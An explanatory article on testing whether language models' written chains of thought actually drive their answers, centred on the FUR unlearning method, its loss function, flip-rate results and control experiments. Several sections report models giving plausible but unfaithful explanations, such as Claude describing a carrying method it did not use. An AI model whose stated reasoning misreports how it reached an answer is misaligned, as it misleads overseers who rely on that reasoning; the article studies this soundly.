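# Using weight edits to test whether a model's stated reasons drive its answers

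## What does it mean for a stated reason to drive an answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons may have played no part in producing the answers. One way to check is to edit the model to remove or alter the knowledge that a written reason relies on, then ask the same question again. A changed answer is evidence that the reason mattered, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the edit may have missed its target or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

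A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions, learned during training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing a particular text, and they are gone when the run ends. If a model supplies a date that wasn't in the prompt, the date came from the weights.

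Models give reasons either before or after they answer. A prompt such as "let's think step by step" makes the model write its reasoning first. This text is called the chain of thought, and researchers who test it usually split it into steps of about one sentence. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer. "Self-explanation" covers both. If the prompt ends where the letter of the chosen option should go, the model has to answer at once, without writing any reasoning. This is called the direct answer, and it shows what the model does with only the question and its weights.

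Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, ran a user study whose rating form contained a convenient example. Could George Washington's own speeches have been recorded live to a compact disc? The model's chain of thought has three steps:

1. Washington was the first US president and lived from 1732 to 1799.
2. The first compact discs came out in the 1980s, more than 180 years after Washington's death.
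3. So nobody could have recorded the speeches to a compact disc during Washington's lifetime.

As an argument this is fine. Whether it describes what happened inside the model is a separate matter.

### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for this distinction come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

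Readers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it more carefully or by checking whether it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so human raters measure plausibility instead. A faithful explanation can also be incorrect. If a model answered Yes to the compact disc question because its weights placed the invention in the 1780s, "Compact discs date from the 1780s" would be a faithful explanation even though it is a terrible argument.

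An explanation can be useful and still be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misreported what the model had relied on.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found such a gap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues,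 2026) argues more generally that genuine introspection is unlikely, because the same process generates both the answer and the explanation, with no access to information about how the answer arose. That seems a good reason not to assume that written reasoning is faithful, but it doesn't show that it is always unfaithful. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found that its activations did represent the intermediate step in its chain of thought, the square root of 64.

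Tutek and colleagues tested whether convincing reasoning steps are also faithful. They had 15 volunteers rate how well each of 100 steps supported the model's answer, and compared the ratings with how far the answer's probability fell when they weakened that step in the weights. The correlation was only 0.15. The exact figure is not very reliable, because only one person rated each step and the sample left out steps whose removal made little difference in either direction. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), did find a positive correlation, using a different internal test and GPT-4o as the rater. But they compared whole models on a small sample, and urged caution themselves. Better models could well write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, even if the more convincing steps in any one model's reasoning are no more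 likely to be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend asking how faithful explanations are, for which tasks and on which inputs, rather than whether they are faithful. An explanation loses information because it only approximates the process it describes, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input where the two diverge.

### What would make the compact disc step a real reason

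Step 2 is a real reason only if the model's weights associate compact discs with the late twentieth century and processing the question activates that association. The association must then combine with information about when Washington lived, and the mismatch must raise the probability of No. The answer should also have shifted if the weights had associated compact discs with the 1780s instead.

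The model could also reach No in many other ways. It might link compact discs to "modern" and Washington to "old" without using any dates. It might have learned from quiz questions that the answer is usually No when a historical figure is paired with a gadget. Or it might use the fact that nobody could record sound in Washington's lifetime, which makes the date of the compact disc irrelevant. A model can also use two or three of these routes at once. Step 2 would read the same in each case. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of small synthetic tasks, makes the general point that a chain can be consistent from start to finish and still be a post-hoc explanation if it lacks a causal link between step and answer.

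At least for short questions, models sometimes combine facts the way a chain of thought describes, with one fact serving as an intermediate step. Anthropic found that when Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activations first represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the output changed to Sacramento. According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers have found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model.

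Where would the date of the compact disc be? Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, processes each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that the feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of the weights and proposed that they work as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

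$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V,$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, $K$ and $V$ are two matrices of weights, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. Each row of $K$ is a "key" that responds to some pattern in the text. The stronger the response, the more of the matching row of $V$, the "value", the layer adds to its output, and that makes certain next words more likely.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look at the texts that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or phrases ending in a time range. The common picture of feed-forward layers as a store of facts comes from this work. It is also why many methods for changing a model's knowledge, including the one Tutek and colleagues use, alter the second of the two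 matrices.

A fact probably isn't stored in a single memory, though. In Geva and colleagues' own data, a typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single memory in it. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call the fact-store view "at best, an oversimplification". They found that the method that is supposed to find a fact in a handful of neurons also picked out two neurons for whether a word like "this" or "these" is singular or plural. Edits to facts also often failed to carry over to the reversed statement. For example, a model edited to give a different capital for Canada might not answer "Canada" when asked which country that city is the capital of. They conclude that the feed-forward weights hold patterns of word use, not knowledge.

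The layers that matter most for recalling facts also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed that early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention layers matter more in models based on Qwen. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), disabling feed-forward layers gave the strongest factual signal, while disabling attention gave a weaker but still substantial one.

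A test of stated reasons requires only that changing the feed-forward layers stops the model from using the compact disc's date. The layers don't have to contain "knowledge" in a philosopher's sense. But if an edit merely makes one phrasing of the date less likely, the model may still be using the date, and an unchanged No is only weak evidence that the date didn't drive the answer.

### The causal test

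All these experiments rely on reasoning that is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that treat causes as means of manipulating their effects. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain. Similarly, Step 2 and the answer could both come from some third thing, and looking at how reliably they occur together won't show whether the step drives the answer.

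So the test is to intervene on the supposed cause, hold everything else fixed and read the answer. Say a model gives answer $y$ to the compact disc question with probability $p(y)$. The researcher changes one thing, $z$, which might be the model's hold on when compact discs appeared, and asks again. The effect of $z$ is

$$p(y) - p(y \mid z \text{ changed}).$$

If the drop is large enough for another option to overtake $y$, the model's answer changes, which counts as a flip. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey of research on the inner workings of models, classifies such experiments as causal mediation analysis. A mediator is anything on the path between input and output, and the survey also quantifies its influence as the change in some measure of the output after the intervention.

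Holding everything else fixed is the difficult part, because no weight is used only for the compact disc. An edit aimed at its date will also affect other things, and some of those effects might change the answer by themselves.

### Deleting the text and deleting the knowledge

The easiest intervention is to delete step 2 from the chain of thought, return the rest to the model, and check whether it still answers No. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the compact disc's date was unnecessary, because the date is still in the model's weights. The question mentions a compact disc, and reading it may be enough for the model to retrieve the date again without step 2. Tutek and colleagues raise this objection to tests that only perturb the text.

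Changing the sentence has a different problem. If the edited step dates the first compact discs to the 1780s and the model now answers Yes, the model is following the edited step, but that doesn't establish that the true date produced the original No.

A stated reason can be faithful in two senses. Contextual faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written reasoning as text in the prompt. Parametric faithfulness means that the answer depends on knowledge in the model's weights (also called parameters) that matches the written reasoning. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that tests which use only a model's outputs measure self-consistency, meaning whether those outputs agree with each other, rather than faithfulness.

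An explanation can have one property without the other. Suppose the model's direct answer is already No. The written chain of thought is then unnecessary, and deleting any part of it may not change the answer. Yet the model could still have used the compact disc's date internally to reach its direct answer, in which case step 2 accurately reports that unwritten reasoning. Tutek and colleagues make this point about post-hoc reasoning generally. Conversely, a model might copy its final answer from step 3 while the weights behind step 2 contribute nothing to that answer.

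This is also why their test compares direct answers before and after the change to the weights. A model that has lost the date will probably write a different chain of thought, and if its answer then changes, we can't tell whether the missing knowledge or the new text caused the change. The comparison assumes that the model reaches its answer in the same way whether or not it writes out its reasoning. Tutek and colleagues keep only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. This helps, but it is weak evidence that the model reached both answers in the same way, as the many routes to No in the compact disc case show.

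A parametric test also has a limitation, in that it examines only the knowledge that the chain puts into words, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. If a habit learned from quiz questions produced the No, erasing the three written steps one by one would not reveal that habit.

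### Ways of intervening inside a model

Five kinds of intervention come up repeatedly in this research. Each would look different on the compact disc question.

- Unlearning is further training that lowers a model's ability to produce or use chosen information. Here it would make the content of step 2 less likely to come out.
- Model editing changes a model so that it treats one chosen fact as different and leaves other facts alone, for instance by moving the compact disc's invention to the 1780s.
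- Ablation removes or zeroes a component or direction inside the model, such as the feed-forward output at the words "compact disc".
- Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another. A researcher could run the same question about a quill pen and paste its values in where the model processes "compact disc".
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal values while it runs, perhaps one that stands for "eighteenth century".

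Unlearning and model editing usually change the weights. Activation patching and steering leave the weights alone and affect only the run in which they are applied. Ablation also normally lasts for one run, although zeroing the corresponding weights makes it permanent. In Anthropic's work on rhyme, researchers subtracted the concept "rabbit" from Claude's activations as it began the second line of a couplet, and the line ended in "habit" instead. This did not change the weights, so the next run starts from the same model.

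A change to the weights stays in place for every later question, so a researcher can ask the altered model in several phrasings when compact discs were invented and check that the date is gone. Any damage the edit did elsewhere also remains when the model answers the question about Washington.

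## How does the unlearning test work, and what did it find?

The main test that relies on such a lasting change is Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR). Tutek and colleagues take one sentence of a model's chain of thought, train the model until that sentence becomes less likely, and check whether the direct answer changes. If it does, they count the sentence as faithful. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing. Other researchers have since run the same procedure on more models.

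FUR is one version of what Tutek and colleagues call the parametric faithfulness framework, which has two stages. In the first, a researcher uses the model's written reasoning to decide what to change in the weights, makes the change, and checks that it affected the target and little else. In the second, the researcher compares the altered model's direct answers or written reasoning with the original's. The framework allows any method of changing weights. Tutek and colleagues chose unlearning after trying ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing single facts. Both need the fact in a structured format, which sentences from a chain of thought rarely have, and neither worked well with paraphrases.

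### From a chain of thought to an altered model

For each question, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The model sees the question with its answer options, followed by the start of a reply: "The single, most likely answer is (". The researchers read off the probability of each option's letter as the next token and rescale these to add up to 1. The most likely letter is the direct answer.
2. The model writes a chain of thought for the same question and then picks a letter again. If the two answers differ, the question drops out.
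3. Software splits the chain into sentences and marks the content words, which here means nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and numbers. Sentences with fewer than two content words drop out. Most of these are stray list numbers.
4. One sentence becomes the forget set. Each content word in it supplies a training pair, with the preceding text as the input and the word itself as the output to discourage.
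5. Four sentences, taken at random from the chains of four other questions, become the retain set. The altered model should predict the content words in these just as the original did.
6. The model trains for five iterations, each of which is a single update covering the whole forget set. Only the second feed-forward matrix in each layer changes, which is $V$ in the formula for a feed-forward layer.
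7. The altered model gives a direct answer. The researchers then go back to the original weights and repeat the process for the next sentence.

The second sentence of the compact disc chain, for example, places the first compact discs in the 1980s, more than 180 years after Washington's death. One training pair has everything up to "in the" as its input and "1980s" as its output. Other pairs target "compact", "discs", "180", "Washington" and "death". FUR therefore makes the model worse at completing this sentence in general, not only at producing the date. In early trials, Tutek and colleagues also unlearned the small words in between, but the models became less fluent and often could no longer write out their reasoning.

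FUR only tests questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, which excludes quite a few. Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, got 61% of questions about sports right when answering directly and 79% right after a chain of thought, so its answer must have changed on at least 18% of them. FUR excludes all of these, including the ones where writing out the reasoning helped, so it can only assess chains that didn't change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran FUR on questions to which they had added a hint at an answer the model hadn't originally chosen. For one combination of model, dataset and hint, none of the cases they wanted to examine had matching answers, so they couldn't run the test.

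### The loss function

The obvious way to make a model forget a text is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards. It adjusts the weights to increase the loss that training normally reduces, which lowers the log probability of the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this ruins models very quickly. When they used it to remove a set of fictional biographies from a Llama 2 model, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. This happens because gradient ascent keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has forgotten the text.

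Their alternative, which FUR uses, is negative preference optimization (NPO). The name refers to preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected responses. Let $x$ be the preceding text, $y$ the word to forget, and $r$ the new probability of that word divided by the old one:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

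Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. It shrinks towards zero as $r$ does. The loss for gradient ascent is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which has no lower limit.

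To see how hard NPO pushes, write $u = \log r$, so that $r^\beta = e^{\beta u}$. Then

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}}{du} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta e^{\beta u}}{1 + e^{\beta u}} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

The old probability is a constant, so $u$ has the same gradient with respect to the weights as $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

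Gradient ascent has the same formula with a weight of 1 in place of the fraction. Tutek and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. The fraction starts at 1, when $r = 1$. It falls to about 0.89 if training cuts the probability of "1980s" to a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.77 if training cuts it to a hundredth.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. They also compared unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. Only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data made the model convincingly forget a tenth of these authors while keeping most of its other abilities.

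In FUR, though, this brake has little effect. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a word's probability has to fall by a factor of about 59,000 before the weight drops to a half. Even in the setting where FUR's edits were strongest, they cut the targeted sentence's probability by about 72% on average, and a drop of that size leaves the weight above 0.9. Over five updates, NPO is therefore nearly the same as gradient ascent. The small number of updates and the low learning rate (the size of each update) probably do more than the brake to keep the model intact.

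The rest of the protection comes from a second term, which penalises changes on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{K}_{\text{RT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's predictions for the next token differ from the old model's, and it is zero when they are identical. FUR minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \mathcal{K}_{\text{RT}}$, weighting the two terms equally. At the first update the two models are still identical, so the KL term has no gradient and the update is pure gradient ascent. From the second update on, the KL term pulls the new model's predictions back towards the old model's.

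### Checking the edit and choosing its strength

Tutek and colleagues use three checks. Efficacy is how far the edit lowered the probability of the targeted step:

$$E = \frac{p_{\mathcal{M}}(s) - p_{\mathcal{M}^*}(s)}{p_{\mathcal{M}}(s)},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the original model, $\mathcal{M}^*$ the altered one, and $p(s)$ the length-adjusted probability of step $s$ after the question and the earlier steps. They don't aim for an efficacy of 1. A model that could never produce the sentence would probably have lost its fluency too, so they want the step to become an unlikely line of reasoning rather than an impossible one.

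Specificity is the share of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset that stay the same after the edit. These questions sometimes need the information that the edit removes, particularly in the sports dataset, so a precise edit can still score low. The last check is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Running it after every edit would have taken too much compute, so it was run only for the steps of ten randomly chosen chains per model and dataset, about 50 edits.

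Stronger edits remove more and damage more, and the learning rate controls the strength. For each model and dataset, Tutek and colleagues tried several rates on 30 questions and chose the one with the highest efficacy among those whose specificity rounded to at least 95%. That allows one changed answer in 20, on average. The figures for Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, show the trade-off:

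| Learning rate | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Chains with a flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 4.6 | 99.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.000005 | 16.0 | 98.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.00001 | 39.4 | 94.8 | 33.3 |
| 0.00003 | 69.5 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| 0.00005 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 90.0 |
| 0.0001 | 80.6 | 59.5 | 96.7 |

The rule gives a learning rate of 0.00001, since 94.8 rounds to 95. To their credit, Tutek and colleagues didn't look at flips when choosing it. That matters because a learning rate three times higher would have raised the share of chains with a flip from a third to 87%. The 95% threshold is reasonable, but it is a convention, and a flip rate from FUR means little without its efficacy and specificity.

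At the chosen rates, the controls look good. Average specificity ranged from 94.8% to 99.5%, and MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 percentage points. Efficacy varied much more, from 11% for Phi-3 mini on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) to 72% for Mistral 7B on OpenBookQA (elementary science questions).

### Scoring the compact disc chain

FUR produces two scores. The soft score, ff-soft, belongs to a single step. It is the fall in the probability of the original direct answer $y$ after unlearning step $i$:

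$$\text{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid \mathcal{M}) - p(y \mid \mathcal{M}^{(i)*}).$$

The hard score, ff-hard, is 1 for the whole chain if unlearning at least one step flips the answer, and 0 otherwise. Tutek and colleagues argue that one such step is enough to show that the chain captured the gist of the model's internal reasoning. That is a lenient standard for a long chain, so Sun and colleagues added ff-cont, the share of steps whose unlearning flips the answer.

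Here is how the compact disc question might come out. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step unlearned | Probability of No | ff-soft | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | | |
| 1. Washington's dates | 0.82 | 0.08 | No |
| 2. Date of the compact disc | 0.35 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3. Conclusion | 0.93 | −0.03 | No |

Suppose also that the edit lowered the probability of the second step from 0.020 to 0.011 and that 19 of the 20 other questions kept their answers. Efficacy is then 45% and specificity 95%, so the edit passes. The chain gets an ff-hard of 1, because unlearning the compact disc's date changed the answer from No to Yes, and an ff-cont of one third. The small negative score means unlearning the conclusion made the model slightly more confident in No. Tutek and colleagues show a real chain in which, similarly, unlearning one piece of background information made the original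 answer more likely and unlearning any other step made it less likely.

The hard score is even more lenient than it looks. It counts a flip after any of the five iterations, according to *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026). If the probability of No dipped to 0.45 after the third iteration and recovered to 0.60 by the fifth, the chain would still score 1. With five iterations for each step, an eight-step chain has 40 chances to flip.

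### How often the answer changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. They used up to 250 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets: the three already mentioned, the sports questions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of chains in which unlearning at least one step flipped the answer. The second is the percentage of individual steps whose unlearning flipped the answer, which they report for four of the datasets.

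| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.6 / 19.8 | 44.3 / 19.0 | 29.3 / 12.6 | 30.7 / 14.3 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4 / 23.8 | 68.6 / 29.8 | 64.9 / 25.6 | 71.0 / 27.4 | 85.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0 / 23.3 | 60.0 / 32.1 | 45.3 / 21.2 | 48.2 / 22.1 | 44.4 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39.1 / 16.2 | 46.2 / 20.9 | 54.0 / 25.4 | 22.2 / 8.2 | 29.1 |

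Between 22% and 86% of chains contained at least one step whose unlearning changed the answer, but unlearning any given step changed it only 8% to 32% of the time. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the rate per chain was higher than the rate from a test that inserted a mistake into the written reasoning. The numbers seem reproducible. Mitsuhashi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B on every dataset except TruthfulQA and found that an average of 36.3% of chains had a step that changed the answer when unlearned, against 36.0% in the original.

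The edits differed in strength across models and the chains differed in length, so the table does not rank the models by honesty, or even by faithfulness. On StrategyQA, Phi-3 mini had the lowest rate in the table, but the learning-rate rule had also left it with an efficacy of only 19%, against 65% for Mistral 7B. Llama 3.2 3B typically wrote seven or eight steps and Llama 3 8B about four, so the smaller model had nearly twice as many chances for its answer to flip.

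Length is only part of the explanation, because the smaller Llama model also flipped more often per step. Flips were also concentrated in certain questions. On StrategyQA, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 8.5 steps on average, and 27% of steps produced a flip. If every step had the same independent chance, roughly 93% of chains would contain a flip, but only 71% did, so chains with a flip must often have had several. Some questions may depend on several of the facts in the chain. On others, the model may have been so close to undecided that almost any edit would have changed its answer.

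Tutek and colleagues treat the share of chains where unlearning a step changes the answer as a lower bound on the share that are faithful, since an unchanged answer doesn't show that a chain is unfaithful. The bound holds only if the answers change because the model lost the step's content, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning irrelevant sentences in the same way also changes many answers.

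### What the altered models write

The framework's other comparison uses the reasoning a model writes after the edit. In one OpenBookQA example, a single iteration moved all of Llama 3 8B's probability from its original answer to two alternatives. The edited model then argued against its original answer in a new chain of thought.

To see how common this was, Tutek and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare chains written before and after the edit and judge whether they supported the same option. It classified the new chain as supporting a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the edits affect more than which letter the model chooses.

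These percentages cover only the cases that Tutek and colleagues showed the judge, in which the altered model changed its answer both with and without a chain of thought and the two new answers agreed. A chain of thought that ends in a different answer will usually argue for that answer. The result does rule out the possibility that the model picks a new letter while repeating its old reasons. But it doesn't measure how often unlearning a step changes the written reasoning overall, because the judge was not shown cases where the chain of thought still led to the original answer.

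The weak correlation of 0.15 between ff-soft and human ratings came from steps chosen for their large effects. For 60 of the 100 steps, unlearning moved more than half of the total probability away from the original answer. For another 20 it moved between a quarter and a half away, and for the last 20 it moved at least a quarter towards the original answer. The raters were all graduate students familiar with language processing. If people could recognise the steps that FUR identifies as important, contrasts this large should have made it easy. Either those steps don't look important to readers, or ff-soft partly measures something other than how much the model relies on a step. The user study can't distinguish between these explanations.

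### Cost and a low-rank variant

A full run on one dataset took nearly 18 hours on one or two graphics cards, depending on the size of the model. Evaluation took most of that time, and the unlearning itself took only about two and a half hours. That is manageable for chains of four to ten sentences, but FUR needs a separate edit for each step, so it would take longer on reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. The edits can run in parallel, and Tutek and colleagues suggest training another model to pick the steps most worth unlearning.

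Tutek and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains fewer parameters than the full edit. It leaves the original matrix unchanged and learns a correction to it, formed by multiplying two much thinner matrices. The rank sets how many independent directions the correction can use. With ranks of 8, 32 and 128, on 30 questions each from StrategyQA and the sports dataset, the two Llama models flipped their answers about as often as with the full edit, and sometimes more often, though the learning rates had to be tens of times higher. For Llama 3.2 3B, every version of the edit flipped exactly the same questions. They take this as a hint that the targeted knowledge occupies only a few directions in that model. The result would also fit the simpler explanation that some questions flip easily whatever the edit, and 30 questions per dataset are too few to tell which explanation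 is right.

FUR requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't run it on closed models such as GPT or Claude, though the companies that own those models could. All the published results are for multiple-choice questions in English. Tutek and colleagues avoided arithmetic because they expected facts to be easier to unlearn than procedures, so the flip rates may not carry over to a model working through a proof or debugging a program.

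### Unlearning the beliefs behind wrong answers

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, also unlearn a model's own explanations, but they do so to correct mistakes. If a false belief led the model to a wrong answer, suppressing that belief should help correct the answer. This method would make little sense if explanations were unrelated to answers, so its success could be indirect evidence that they are related.

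One example from Niwa and colleagues asks which of four animals has the best camouflage in the Sahara. OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, over the horned viper. To find the belief responsible, the researchers give the model the question and its own wrong answer, and have it fill in a blank between them with the fact that leads from the question to the answer. OLMo wrote that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand.

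The search for this text works one token at a time. The model proposes eight possible next tokens. For each of them, the method completes the sentence and measures how likely the given answer would then be. It ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of two log probabilities,

$$S = \lambda \log P_{\text{forward}} + (1 - \lambda)\log P_{\text{backward}},$$

and keeps the best four. The forward part favours text that the model would naturally write after the question, and the backward part favours text that makes the answer likely. The weight $\lambda$ shifts towards the backward part as the sentence grows, though with their settings it only moves from about 0.57 to 0.43.

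They then train the model with gradient ascent on the false beliefs and, at half the weight, ordinary training on beliefs that lead to the correct answers. They tested this on three open models of about 7 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets. Afterwards, the models correctly answered 87% to 94% of the training questions they had previously missed, without writing any beliefs down. Accuracy on unseen questions rose by 2 to 4 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For example, OLMo's accuracy on unseen OpenBookQA questions rose from 71.7% to 75.4%, but it fell to 65.8% when the model was trained the same way on only the answers, without beliefs.

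Corrected answers on the training questions are weak evidence that a model's stated reasons drive its answers. Niwa and colleagues suppress text that includes the wrong answer along with the belief, and strengthen text that includes the right answer. A model trained that way should improve on those questions even if its beliefs had nothing to do with its mistakes, and the version trained only on answers fixed 83% to 93% of them. FUR mostly avoids this problem because its forget set comes from the reasoning alone, but the last step of a chain often names the chosen option. In an example from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, the answer flipped after the model unlearned a step stating that eyeglasses, option A, refract light.

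The gains on unseen questions are more interesting because the training included no answers to those questions. They suggest that explanations contain useful information that answers alone don't. But the training strengthened true beliefs while suppressing false ones, so the improvement may have come from learning good explanations rather than from unlearning bad ones.

It is also unclear whether OLMo held the belief about gyrfalcons before anyone asked. The search looks for a sentence that makes the wrong answer likely, and a fluent model can usually produce one. Only 20% to 30% of the text of the false beliefs matched the models' training data. Niwa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had formed new beliefs by combining pieces of information, but the overlap would be just as low if the models had made up a justification when asked.

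## Did the answer change because the reason was erased, or because the model was damaged?

When an answer changes after an edit, FUR attributes the change to the loss of the targeted step. But the edit also alters weights that the model uses for other things, and that alone could change the answer. Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured how often this happens by adding control edits, which used the same training on text that wasn't the model's stated reason. In Llama 3 8B, unlearning real steps changed the answer for 36.3% of chains on average, compared with 22.1% for irrelevant sentences.

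Erasing real steps still flipped the answer more often than erasing irrelevant ones, so the test has some value. But a single flip is weak evidence that a step was faithful, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without the rate for irrelevant steps as a comparison.

### The control edits

Mitsuhashi and colleagues (ACL 2026 student workshop) worried that FUR's training might destabilise the model whatever text it uses, or that the model might unlearn a step's wording but not the claim it expresses.

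The irrelevant-step control tests for general instability by replacing the target step with a sentence from another chain in the dataset, of similar length and with as few shared content words as possible. For the compact disc question, the model might unlearn a sentence about whales instead of the one about the 1980s. The word-shuffle control keeps the target's words but scrambles their order, so the model unlearns "1980s", "discs" and "death" in a string that no longer makes a clear claim.

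In their eyeglasses example, unlearning the step about refracting light changed the answer, but so did unlearning a sentence about things that take decades to decompose.

Each cell below gives the percentage of chains with a changed answer after unlearning real steps, irrelevant sentences and shuffled steps, in that order.

| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 68.2 / 36.4 / 56.6 | 40.6 / 22.3 / 27.4 | 14.2 / 13.8 / 12.8 |
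| OpenBookQA | 69.6 / 41.7 / 51.8 | 43.1 / 23.9 / 28.9 | 25.0 / 17.8 / 16.0 |
| Sports | 63.1 / 62.5 / 50.0 | 26.9 / 17.0 / 19.3 | 26.8 / 22.2 / 23.2 |
| StrategyQA | 69.4 / 41.6 / 45.7 | 34.4 / 25.3 / 23.1 | 25.0 / 29.7 / 29.7 |
| Average | 67.6 / 45.6 / 51.0 | 36.3 / 22.1 / 24.7 | 22.8 / 20.9 / 20.4 |

On the 8B model, edits based on irrelevant sentences flipped about 61% as many answers as edits based on real steps, and edits based on shuffled steps flipped about 68% as many. The gap between real steps and irrelevant sentences was roughly twice as wide on the two science datasets as on sports and StrategyQA.

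In six of the eight combinations for the two smaller models, shuffled steps caused more flips than irrelevant sentences. This could be because losing the words themselves does some harm. But a shuffled step still puts "compact discs" near "1980s", and Mitsuhashi and colleagues concede that a model may infer the original sentence from the jumble. Some of these flips may therefore come from losing the content, which makes word shuffling a strict control.

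Answers flipped more often after longer chains, but the flip rate in the controls also rose with length, as expected if each extra step gives the answer another chance to flip. The higher flip rate alone therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning is more faithful.

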